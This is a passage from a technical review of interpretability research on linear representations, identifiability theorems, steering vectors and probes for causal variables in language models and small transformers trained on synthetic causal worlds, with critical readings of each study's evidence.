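plus a constant. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can estimate this number from the pixels. Any two models that fit both datasets must therefore agree on z, except for its scale and starting point.

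Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 datasets, one unfiltered and n + 1 filtered, are typically enough to learn n concepts. The filters must vary enough in the concepts they select and the values they favour, and for any two concepts, some filter must use the first but not the second. Earlier theorems usually required about as many datasets as Z has dimensions. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the new theorem requires seven datasets instead of about 1,000. It recovers each concept's value up to scale and shift, but the vectors a only up to a linear map, so the angles between them remain undetermined. In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden dimensions, the recovered values matched the true ones with an R² of 0.94 to 0.99.

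Because the method leaves out the graph, it can't predict the effects of interventions. If we filter Cheryl's diary for the days when she eats a banana, the filtered data are the same in all three worlds that fit her observed frequencies. Similarly, the method might find directions for smoking and cancer, but it couldn't predict how much steering one should change the other. The theory also assumes that concepts are linear in Z, so it can't explain why they would become linear in a trained network.

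Rajendran and colleagues used their framework to modify a steering method called inference-time intervention. One version of this method steers a model by adding the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. They argue that if the answers are diverse enough, differences unrelated to truth cancel out in the average. Their modification gives more weight to answers whose questions resemble the current one, which replaces the fixed steering vector with a matrix applied to an encoding of the question.

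On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, LLaMA 7B scored 25.7% without steering, 28.8% with the fixed vector and 29.5% with the matrix. The matrix also shifted the model's output probabilities further, with a KL divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.27 for the vector. The small gain does not test the identifiability theorem, because the method assumes that the model already represents truth linearly.

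### What next-token predictions determine

A language model compares thousands of possible next tokens after every context, although it isn't trained on separate filtered datasets. Park and colleagues showed that an invertible matrix can change all the final activations and unembedding vectors without changing any prediction. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves the converse for a large family of models. Under mild conditions, the representations of two models that make the same predictions can differ only by a linear map.

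Take two models with d-dimensional activations h and h̃ and the same predictions. Their log-odds between any token y and a reference token y₀ must agree:

h · (u(y) − u(y₀)) = h̃ · (ũ(y) − ũ(y₀))

Now choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ span the first model's whole space. This is possible in almost any model with enough tokens, and researchers call it the diversity condition. If the columns of L and L̃ contain these differences for the two models, then

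Lᵀh = L̃ᵀh̃,  so  h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L̃ᵀ h̃

The same matrix relates the two activations after every text. The hospital model therefore can't store c + s² at the final layer, although it can do so earlier in the network.

The theorem assumes identical predictions, which would require unlimited data and computing power. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that models' representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other as dataset size and model capacity increased. But two models with nearly the same training loss can still have very different log-odds. If one model gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the loss barely changes, but the log-odds differ by about 6.9.

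*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and lets the two models have different numbers of dimensions. If activations have three coordinates but all the differences between unembedding vectors lie in a plane, the coordinate perpendicular to that plane has no effect on the predictions. It can contain anything, including a nonlinear function of the other two. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when suitable linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the scores.

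Suppose we add the question "Does the patient smoke?" to the end of a hospital note. The model treats this question linearly if multiplying the final activation before the question by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector gives the relevant part of the final activation after it. A linear probe on the activation before the question can then predict the model's log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that if this property depends only on the parts of the activations that affect predictions, then either all models with the same predictions have it or none do.

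The equation for h implies that, when the diversity condition holds, the final activation is a linear function of the next-token log-odds, so every linear probe computes a weighted sum of them. An exact probe for smoking therefore exists only if the log-odds of "yes" after the question equal a weighted sum of the log-odds between possible next words before the question, plus a constant, with the same weights for every note. For a perfect predictor, whether this holds depends only on the probabilities of text, not on the architecture. The theorem leaves open whether real text has this property for smoking or any other variable.

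Marconato and colleagues also show that, within the part of the space that affects predictions, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of those of the other in every context. In principle, pairs of meaningless strings could also meet this condition.

Researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the full vectors, including in parts that might vary without changing the model's predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the diversity condition holds in these models or something about architecture or training favours solutions with parallel differences. The gradient-descent argument of Jiang and colleagues is one possible version of the second explanation.

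### From activations to beliefs

These theorems relate one model's activations to another's, but they don't connect either to the world. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, attempt this with a model of language in which hidden concepts generate both the context x and the next token. Any causal graph without loops may connect the concepts. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be all the combinations of their values, such as "smoker with cancer". Their theorem then gives the final activation as

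h(x) ≈ A [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b

where A and b are the same for every context. The activation is thus a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign. By contrast, Shai and colleagues found that small transformers represented the probabilities themselves linearly. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 nearly coincide on a linear scale, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

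The theorem has demanding conditions. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. The proof also uses d + 1 tokens whose log-odds determine the whole activation, and these tokens must be nearly equivalent as evidence about the concepts, so a word like "smoker" is unlikely to qualify. But the entries of A come from differences in the evidence these tokens give about the concepts, so smaller differences reduce both the signal and the error. The conditions don't clearly ensure that the error shrinks faster than the signal.

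A linear map from beliefs to activations also doesn't guarantee a linear map back. A belief about twenty yes-or-no concepts assigns a probability to each of over a million combinations, but a typical activation has only a few thousand dimensions, so different beliefs can produce the same activation.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data from random causal graphs. Linear classifiers recovered the hidden concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables, and they worked whether the graphs had few or many arrows. The researchers also trained classifiers for Park and colleagues' 27 word-pair concepts in several families of language models. Each classifier's weights aligned with the activation difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for other concepts. This is weak evidence for the theorem because the classifiers learned from the same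 word pairs used to compute the differences, and unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in large models.

In Liu and colleagues' analysis, steering towards "smoker" adds the same amount to the log-probability of every combination that includes smoking, just as Bayes's rule does with new evidence about smoking. If final activations have the form given by the equation, steering towards "smoker" would therefore also raise the probability of cancer, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. In the hospital where 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have cancer, raising the probability of smoking from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise that of cancer from 0.038 to 0.08. Steering towards "Cheryl ate a banana" would likewise raise the probability of a migraine, even if bananas don't cause migraines, because the steering would work like evidence and not like an intervention.

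Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a simpler formula in which each concept has its own entries:

h(x) ≈ A [log P(smoker | x), log P(non-smoker | x), log P(cancer | x), …] + b

Here a push can change the entries for smoking without changing those for cancer, which is isolation. But the derivation assumes that the context nearly determines every concept. If a note already gives the results of a cancer test, learning that the patient smokes should hardly change the diagnosis. The formula therefore doesn't cover the more interesting case, in which the note leaves it uncertain whether the patient has cancer.

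An analyst who sees only the activations also doesn't know A, and many choices of A and concept probabilities reproduce the same activations. The model's predictions alone can't settle which choice is right, so *Concept Component Analysis* narrows the options by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any context. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into features, also favour solutions with few active features. The new method applies this preference to probabilities instead of log-probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certain, not absent.

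### Many steering vectors for one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model has only one steering vector for a given behaviour. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to an activation changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if an activation has three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two, we can change the third coordinate of a steering vector without changing the output.

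Large models may have no nonzero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, because J has far more rows (one for each token, perhaps 50,000) than columns (one for each dimension, perhaps 4,000). Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that outputs vary in far fewer dimensions, but their experiments don't measure J. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction with no effect on one text may affect another. At the final layer, the diversity condition rules out such directions, because no nonzero vector is perpendicular to every difference in a set that spans the space.

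They tested formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v at a middle layer from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random perpendicular vectors to v, keeping its length about the same, and generated text from 100 new prompts. They scored the text for each trait mainly by using word lists, such as lists of formal and informal words. With ten random vectors per trait, scores for the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, well below the usual 0.2 threshold for a small effect.

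Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that many different vectors produce nearly the same behaviour. But random vectors alone scored 96 to 101% as high as the original steering vector. A random direction should not make text formal, so steering most likely had little effect on the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also expected the scores of texts produced with the original and altered vectors to be highly correlated, but the average correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. They estimate that only 20 to 25% of a random vector's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the output, so the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism in their proof.

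A simpler argument supports a weaker version of their conclusion. In the four-word vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) raised the probability of a feminine word equally and differed only in their effect on the probability of a French word. At the final layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions, fixing a vector's effect on the log-odds of one concept leaves 4,095 dimensions free. Someone who measures only politeness therefore can't identify "the politeness vector", even if all the vectors with the same effect on politeness have different side effects.

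Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of extra assumption that could help restore uniqueness, but did not test them:

- **Independence:** If the activation is a linear mixture of independent traits, and at most one of them follows a bell curve, a standard method called independent component analysis recovers each trait's direction up to scale and order.
- **Sparsity:** If the true vector has only a few nonzero entries, and the measurements of its effects are varied enough, an algorithm that prefers sparse solutions can find it.
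- **Several environments:** If a trait has a stable effect across prompts or models while misleading correlations change, comparing them can filter out the misleading part. Full uniqueness still needs further assumptions.
- **Consistency across layers:** If a trait's vector at one layer must turn into its vector at the next, fewer candidates remain, though possibly still more than one.

Independence is a poor assumption for smoking and cancer, because a causal link normally makes two variables dependent. Comparing environments is more promising for causal questions, for example by comparing patients before and after a smoking ban.

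### Where the network fixes its own axes

Sparsity depends on the choice of axes. The vector (1, 0) has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two. Such a rotation leaves the softmax output unchanged if the unembedding vectors are rotated the same way, so no set of axes is special at the softmax.

In many networks, each neuron adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply the function and rotate back, we get (1, −1), because the rotated pair is about (1.41, 0) and the function leaves it unchanged. The rotation therefore changes what the network computes. We can reorder the neurons or multiply them by positive numbers without changing the output, if we adjust the next weights to compensate,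 but we can't mix them freely. The nonlinearity gives the neurons definite axes, though those axes may not match human concepts.

If the axes match human concepts even roughly, researchers could look for steering vectors that combine the outputs of only a few neurons. The sparsity assumption would then apply to axes that don't depend on the researchers' choice of coordinates.

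## Small transformers trained on worlds with known causes

Nobody knows the full causal graph of the world behind a large language model's training text, so researchers can't check the model's internal directions against it. They can run that check on a small transformer trained on text about a world they invent. They write the causal equations, generate text from them, train the transformer on that text alone, and compare its activations with the equations. They can also change the activations and test whether the transformer's answers change as the equations require.

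### Looking for the arrows

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, looked inside a transformer for the causal arrows themselves. Each of their worlds has four variables, and the value of each variable is

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ Vᵢ + noise

where the sum runs over the variables with lower numbers. The weight w₁₂ is the strength of the arrow from V1 to V2, and a weight of zero means that there is no arrow. The weight w₂₂ is a constant that belongs to V2 alone. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible worlds, and the researchers used all of them.

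The training text is in an invented language with two kinds of string. A data string gives a world's four-letter code, up to two interventions and the values of the variables in one noisy sample. An inference string gives the code, one or two observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had under those interventions. These means and standard deviations are answers to counterfactual questions. For example, suppose V2 = V1 + noise, and we observe V1 = 1 and V2 = 1.3. The noise must have been 0.3, so if V1 had been −2 with the same noise, V2 would have been −1.7.

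The transformer had 12 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. For 1,000 randomly chosen worlds, its training text contained data strings but no inference strings. To answer counterfactual questions about these worlds, it had to apply a method of inference learned on other worlds to what it had learned about each world from noisy samples. Its average error on the means was 0.016, compared with 0.017 on worlds for which the training text included both kinds of string and 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. Numbers in this language come in steps of 0.1, so most of the answers must have been exactly right.

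No string in the training text stated the answers, so the "causal parrots" conjecture of Zečević and colleagues rules out this kind of generalisation. The result is a weaker challenge to Pearl's objection about purely observational data, because the text labels every intervention. Arrows in these worlds also always run from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, so the network didn't have to discover their direction, only whether each arrow exists and whether its effect is positive or negative.

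Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to read each weight from the residual stream at the last letter of the world's code. A probe had to choose between −1, 0 and 1, so guessing gives 33%. They trained the probes on 57,049 worlds and tested them on 1,000 others. The best accuracy in any layer was:

| Weight | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant of V1 | 100% |
| Constants of V2, V3 and V4 | 70%, 56%, 50% |
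| Arrows V1 → V2, V2 → V3 and V3 → V4 | 76%, 77%, 69% |
| Arrows V1 → V3, V2 → V4 and V1 → V4 | 67%, 66%, 65% |

The only weight that a linear probe could read almost perfectly is a constant, not the strength of an arrow. The probe clearly recovers some information about the arrows, but it misses much of it. The network must have access to the rest in some form to answer so accurately. It may store the rest nonlinearly, keep it at other token positions, or work it out only after reading the question. Butkus (2025) describes probing the weights with both linear probes and small nonlinear networks. If a nonlinear probe does much better at the same position, that supports the idea that the rest is stored nonlinearly.

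### Editing an arrow

To test whether the network uses these weights, the researchers changed one of them. In their example, V1 has no direct effect on V2, so w₁₂ is 0. The network is given that V1 was −0.8 and V4 was −0.3, and has to predict what each variable would have been if V3 had been 0.9. The researchers altered the activation in layer 3 until the probe read w₁₂ as 1. The network's predictions then matched the correct answers for a world where V1 directly affects V2 with that weight.

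They made this change by gradient descent, not by adding a fixed steering vector. At each step, the method moves the activation slightly in the direction that most increases the probability the probe gives to the new value. A linear probe has one vector for each possible weight, a₋₁, a₀ and a₁. If its current probabilities are p₋₁, p₀ and p₁, the direction of the next step is

p₀ (a₁ − a₀) + p₋₁ (a₁ − a₋₁)

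The probabilities change during the edit, so the direction of each step can change too. But with a linear probe and plain gradient descent, every step lies in the plane spanned by a₁ − a₀ and a₁ − a₋₁. The edit therefore fits the broader definition of a linear representation, which allows a small flat subspace, though it doesn't show that one vector would work for every world.

Only two of the four predictions in the example, V2 and V4, could show whether the edit worked. V1 had already been observed, and nothing in the question changes its causes, so it stays at −0.8 whatever the weights are. V3 is 0.9 because the question sets it. The edit's success in layer 3 is surprising because the linear probe identified w₁₂ correctly there in only 40% of test worlds. Later layers may amplify a component that is still weak in layer 3. If so, this is the reverse of the cases in *Capacity, Responsiveness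 and Alignment*, where directions predicted a concept well but had little effect on later computation. In the conference version, Butkus and Kriegeskorte again report that such edits have predictable effects on the output, and Butkus refers readers to that version for further quantitative results.

Editing an arrow makes heavier demands on a network than editing the value of a variable, because effects multiply along causal paths. The total effect of V1 on V4 is

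w₁₄ + w₁₂w₂₄ + w₁₃w₃₄ + w₁₂w₂₃w₃₄

Raising w₁₂ from 0 to 1 changes the total effect of V1 on V4 by w₂₄ + w₂₃w₃₄. If V2 affects only V4, the total effect rises by 1 when w₂₄ is 1 and falls by 1 when w₂₄ is −1. If V2 affects nothing, the total effect stays the same. Making this edit inside the model should therefore raise its answer in some worlds and lower it in others. A vector added at the final layer can't do this, because it shifts the log-odds between any two tokens by the same amount in every world. The edit has to come early enough for later layers to combine the new weight with the others.

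### One hidden cause with two effects

Mohammadpour and Franke studied the value of a variable in a much simpler world. A cause X is equally likely to be + or −, and each of its two effects, Y1 and Y2, matches X with probability p. The text lists the three values in random order, followed by a separator, so token order gives no information about which variable causes which. The world has three versions, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each version has its own six tokens.

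They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, two layers, one attention head per layer and a 16-dimensional residual stream. In one of the three versions, each transformer received no training on predicting X after both effects. If it still predicted X sensibly there, it must have carried over a way of combining evidence from the other two versions.

With p = 0.8, a good predictor that reads "Y1 is +" should reason as follows. A + is four times as likely if X is + (0.8) as if X is − (0.2), so the odds on X being + rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. The other effect, Y2, can be + in two ways:

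P(Y2 = +) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If Y2 is also +, the odds on X quadruple again to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If Y2 is −, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the odds return to 1 to 1. In log-odds, each effect adds or subtracts log 4, or about 1.39.

The transformers learned these dependencies. Once X had appeared, changing the first effect's value shifted the prediction for the second by no more than the models' ordinary error. Changing X's value shifted that prediction by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60. In the version with missing training, predictions made after both effects had appeared were less accurate than elsewhere but far better than random.

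The network combines the tokens mainly through one attention head, which roughly averages their vectors. After this step, a single direction, called the belief direction, separates sequences with positive effects from those with negative ones. Position along it indicates which value of X the evidence favours. If the two effects disagree, the average falls near the middle.

The network gets the amount of evidence from the final normalisation, a standard step that rescales the residual stream just before the output. Position along this direction can't supply it, because the average of two positive effects lies in about the same place as one positive effect. The vectors that identify X, Y1 and Y2 add up to roughly zero, so the average of any two is about minus half of the third, and the residual stream is shorter after two tokens than after one. The normalisation divides by a measure of this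 length, so it enlarges the belief component when more tokens have appeared. If the length halves, the log-odds double, and odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. In the version with missing training, the stream shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the predicted odds after two agreeing effects were correspondingly too low.

This mechanism limits what a linear probe can find. With p = 0.8, the log-odds of X should be 2.8 higher after one positive effect than after one negative effect, and 5.5 higher after two positive effects than after two negative ones. But just after the attention step, the activations differ by about the same amount and in about the same direction in both cases, so a linear probe that gets the first gap right must get the second wrong. Even in this tiny network, the direction encodes only part of the belief about X, and a nonlinear step computes the rest.

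### Steering the cause and checking both predictions

Mohammadpour and Franke then tested propagation directly. After the network had read one effect, they pushed the activation along the belief direction and checked its predictions for both the cause and the other effect. They measured the push in units, where one unit corresponds to the evidence from a single effect. By Bayes's rule, the two predictions should satisfy

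P(Y2 = +) − 0.5 = (2p − 1) × (P(X = +) − 0.5)

With p = 0.8, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.6. If the network has read "Y1 is +" and a push of one unit multiplies the odds on X by exactly four, the correct predictions are:

| Push | Odds on X = + | P(X = +) | P(Y2 = +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 units | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| −1 unit | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| +1 unit | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
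| +2 units | 64 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

If steering affected only the cause, as isolation predicts, the last column would stay at 0.68. A model that added the same amount to the log-odds of Y2 for each unit would also be wrong. The log-odds for 0.68 are 0.75, so one more unit would raise them to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. The correct response has to level off, because the probability of Y2 should be only 0.8 even when X is certain to be +.

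A push of one unit shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than log(p/(1 − p)), the amount one effect should contribute. The same push had more influence after two effects than after one, by about the factor the final normalisation implies. The prediction for the other effect followed the Bayesian relation across the range of pushes, with the smallest errors for p = 0.9. This is quantitative evidence for propagation, since that prediction moved by about the right amount given how far the cause had moved.

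A push of −2 units is one of the easier tests, because it takes the activation to about where it would have been if the first effect had been −. That situation occurs constantly in training, so any network that predicts well should give good answers there. Pushes beyond the positions that occur in training are more informative. The result also doesn't require a chain of computation from cause to effect inside the network, because both predictions can come directly from the same activation. In 14 of the 45 transformers, the attention head that combines the evidence is in the last layer, so only one feedforward step and the final normalisation come after the push. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a related test that removes any part of the push that would directly alter the encoding of other hidden variables.

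Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their data cannot determine the precise causal role of X. As with Cheryl's diary, a chain in which Y1 causes X and X causes Y2 can fit the data as well as a common cause does. Because the tokens appear in random order, both worlds produce the same training text and therefore the same trained network. However, setting X from outside would change Y1 only in the common-cause world. Pushing the network towards X = + would raise its prediction for an unseen Y1 in both worlds. In the chain, that is the right response to evidence that X = +, but the wrong prediction for an intervention that sets X to +.

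### A network that follows the wrong evidence

In both experiments, a network that used the causal information predicted better throughout training. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) created a conflict between causal evidence and correlation. A hidden variable raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y. For example, suppose doctors give each patient a dose equal to the severity of the illness, and recovery equals the dose minus twice the severity. In the hospital's records, recovery falls by one for every extra unit of the drug, even though giving a particular patient one more unit would raise that patient's recovery by one.

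Xun's worlds have 5 to 12 variables and include nonlinear effects. The network reads a few records from a world and answers questions such as "if we set X to 0.5, what is Y?" Some records are observations. Others are interventions, which state the value that someone gave X and the resulting values of the other variables. Xun trained a separate transformer with 25.7 million parameters for each mix of records and tested it on 50 worlds where the correlation is negative but the true effect is positive. An answer counted as flat if the predicted Y hardly changed with X:

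| Records | Correct direction | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The few reversals in the last row are about what chance would produce, because the intervention records are noisy. In a simulation, even perfect use of those records gave the wrong direction 9% of the time. The 19 reversals in the row above are far too many for noise to explain, though that network was also given intervention records that contradicted the correlation.

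When Xun erased the observations from the mixed context, without retraining, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Its average response to X rose from −0.09 to 0.56 of the true response. So the network could use the interventions, but didn't when observations were present. Doubling the number of intervention records didn't help. Adding observations gradually lowered the number of correct answers among 37 worlds, from 31 with one observation to 22 with two and 17 with four.

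The values in the observations mattered more than whether observations were present. In another comparison of 33 worlds, the network was right in 16 with real observations, 21 with observations from an unrelated world, and 25 with zeros instead. The problem persisted in larger networks. At 0.93 billion parameters, the network trained on mixed records reversed the effect in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the one trained only on interventions.

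Xun suggests that following the correlation was a reasonable policy during training, because most questions were about pairs of variables for which it gives the right answer. A network can therefore have a low average error while being systematically wrong about a rare kind of world, which does not meet the requirements of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

### Transplanting activations and adding a vector

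In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tried to make the mixed-record network use the interventions without removing the observations from its input. Xun fixed the measures and the thresholds for success before collecting the data. The first method was activation patching. Xun ran the network once with the observations and once with zeros in their place, then copied activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the observation records. Copying them in two of the early-to-middle layers restored 89% of the difference in behaviour between the runs. Only 48 of the 608 worlds screened qualified for this test, so the figure describes a selected group.

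In Xun's earlier patching experiments, copying the same positions in any one of the first four layers restored practically all of the difference. Copying them after the last layer restored none, as expected, because no later layer can carry information from those positions to the answer. Copying only the eight components that had looked most important restored about 20%, which was not clearly better than copying random ones. The influence of the observations therefore seems to be spread over many components.

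The transplant removes the misleading observations partway through the computation, before they have distorted it much, rather than inserting a stored causal effect. The network then computes its answer from the interventions. With the observations in place, its activations might contain no usable estimate of the true effect. Xun cites the earlier paper when describing the causal structure as linearly decodable, but that paper's evidence comes from erasing records and patching activations, not from a linear probe.

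Xun reports a large gap between linear and nonlinear readouts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear readout scored 0.70 to 0.74 and a small nonlinear network scored 0.962. But the task was to tell families of worlds apart, not to read the effect of X on Y. When Xun left whole families out of the training data, the score fell as low as 0.366. The gap is evidence that this network encodes some information about the type of world nonlinearly, but it doesn't show how the network represents causal effects.

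The second method was steering. Xun took the average activation over all the observation positions in the run with zeros, subtracted the same average from the run with observations, and added the resulting vector at every one of those positions. To measure success, Xun compared the predicted effects with the true ones in 50 worlds, 23 with positive effects and 27 with negative ones, and fitted a line:

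predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect network would have a = 1 and b = 0. Xun's target was to bring b down to 0.08 or less. The last column, which follows from the other two, gives the true effect at which the line crosses from positive to negative predictions:

| Strength of the push | a | b | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.382 | −0.46 |
| Half | 0.677 | 0.311 | −0.46 |
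| Full | 0.572 | 0.264 | −0.46 |

b falls, but a falls in the same proportion, so on average the full push makes every prediction about 30% smaller. The network still tends to predict a positive effect unless the true effect is strongly negative, so steering does not make it more accurate about the sign of the effect. Computing a new vector for each prompt instead of using one fixed vector changes the results by less than 0.03.

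Xun also tried to steer only when necessary, using a linear probe to detect worlds with a misleading correlation. The detector appeared conservative and reliable during calibration, but in the final test it triggered on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed steering and on about 7% of those that didn't. Xun then steered on every prompt, as in the table, to find out whether the detector was the only problem.

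### What the failure of steering establishes

Xun concludes that linear directions at this site are not enough to elicit the causal behaviour. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because replacing an activation h with h′, as the transplant does, is the same as adding h′ − h. The transplant adds a separate vector at each position, while steering adds the average of those vectors at every position. If one position needs a change of +3 and another needs −1, steering adds +1 to both and corrects neither. Steering may therefore have failed because the observations have to be cancelled number by number, even if each correction is a simple addition.

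It is also doubtful that b measures the influence of the observations. Xun's earlier paper reported almost the same value, 0.386, for the same network on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. Xun attributed that value to a tendency to predict positive effects, because every effect of this kind in the training worlds had been positive. The network trained only on interventions, without any observations, had the same tendency, with b = 0.233. So even removing the observations completely might not have lowered b to the target of 0.08.

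Retraining the intervention-only network on both positive and negative effects improved its answers in worlds like those it was trained on, but b stayed near 0.21 on the CLadder worlds. The source of the remaining bias is unclear, but it doesn't depend on observations, so a steering vector designed to cancel them may have been the wrong way to correct it. The transplant's 89% can't be compared directly with the steering results because they come from different worlds and different measures.

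### When one direction is enough

A fixed steering vector works best when changing a variable moves the activation in the same way whatever else the text contains. Mohammadpour and Franke found that, in their transformers, the activation after the attention step was almost exactly a sum of one contribution from each token, with no extra term for particular combinations. Switching an effect from − to + therefore moves the activation by the same vector whatever the other token is. The network also combines the evidence at a single position before it makes its predictions, so adding a vector there can affect every prediction.

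Xun's observations are spread over many positions, and each record contains different numbers. In the common-cause task, the researchers changed the network's estimate of X, not how it used that estimate, whereas Xun's network needed to give more weight to one type of evidence than to another. No single variable in the world corresponds to that weighting, so theories about how networks represent causal variables give little reason to expect a direction for it.

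The arrows in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's worlds are an intermediate case. Each weight is a definite quantity, and editing one changed the answers correctly in their example, but the linear probes were only partly accurate and the editing method could adapt to each activation. A simple follow-up would add the same vector for w₁₂ in thousands of worlds and compare the new answers with the equations. If the vector represents the arrow, the response of V4 to V1 should change by w₂₄ + w₂₃w₃₄ in every world.

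These worlds would also allow a test that the common-cause experiment couldn't, because nothing there causes X. In a world where V1 causes V2, V2 causes V4 and all the constants are zero, observing V2 to be one unit higher raises the best estimate of V1 by half a unit, since V1 and V2 receive equal amounts of noise. Setting V2 one unit higher doesn't change the estimate of V1. The estimate of V4 changes equally in both cases. The training strings mark observations and interventions with different words, so the network has learned to treat them differently. If we steer it towards a higher V2 without using either word, its prediction for V1 will show whether steering works like an observation or an intervention.

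## Reading causal variables and causal relations in pretrained language models

Researchers who look for a model of the world inside a language model usually start with facts they can check, such as the colour of a disc on a game board or the latitude of a city. Probes can often decode such facts from the activations. A causal relation between two facts is harder to find, and very few researchers have looked for one.

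### Boards, maps and rooms

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the transformer mentioned earlier, to predict legal moves and used nonlinear probes to read the board from its activations. When they edited an activation so that the probe's output showed a different disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found that linear probes could also read the board when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", and that they could edit the model's representation of the board simply by adding vectors to its activations.

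Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied the method to Llama-2. When they gave it the names of places, people and events, linear probes predicted coordinates and dates about as well as nonlinear probes did. The controls described earlier showed that word statistics and spelling explain part of that success.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested facts that exist only in the prompt, so the model could not have memorised them as it could the coordinates of a famous city. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, and nonlinear probes did no better. This result alone is weak evidence of a spatial model, because the relation is a word in the sentence.

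The angles between the relations are more informative. If the model has something like a map, "below" should point the opposite way from "above", and "above and to the right" should be the sum of "above" and "right". The researchers measured how far the vectors at layer 24 were from this ideal, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation:

| Comparison | Full activation space | After dimension reduction |
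|---|---|---|
| "Left" and the reverse of "right" | 15° | 5° |
| "Above" and the reverse of "below" | 63° | 12° |
| "In front" and the reverse of "behind" | 84° | 6° |
| Diagonals such as "above and right" and the sum of their parts (average) | 67° | 6° |

The tidy map appears only after principal component analysis, which keeps the few dimensions in which the vectors vary most. This step can exaggerate a pattern, because two vectors that differ mainly in the discarded dimensions then look alike. In the full space, only the vectors for left and right are close to opposite.

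Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model. They added a vector for one of the relations just before the model generated an object's location, and counted the steering as successful if the answer contained the matching word. Out of 100 cases for each relation, steering worked in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". The overall success rate was 74.3%. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain the far lower score for "behind".

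A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would pass this test without changing how the model represents the objects' positions. For a stricter test, one could steer the model to represent the cup as above the table and then ask it where the table is. If steering changes the represented positions, the model should answer that the table is below the cup.

### Why two readable variables are not a relation

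A model could have separate directions for a city's latitude and its winter temperature, or for smoking and cancer, with nothing connecting the two.

A linear probe learns from contrasting examples, so a probe for a causal relation needs cases where the relation holds and cases where it doesn't. Text about the real world rarely provides both for the same pair of variables. For example, cities further from the equator generally have colder winters in nearly all of it. Researchers therefore have to compare many different pairs of variables, or give the model stories about invented worlds where the relation is absent.

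Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, varied the relation between the two halves of a sentence. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences like these:

| | "So" (cause) | "Yet" (contrast) |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | so he was able to pass | yet he was unable to pass |
| She breaks rules | so she was unable to join | yet she was able to join |

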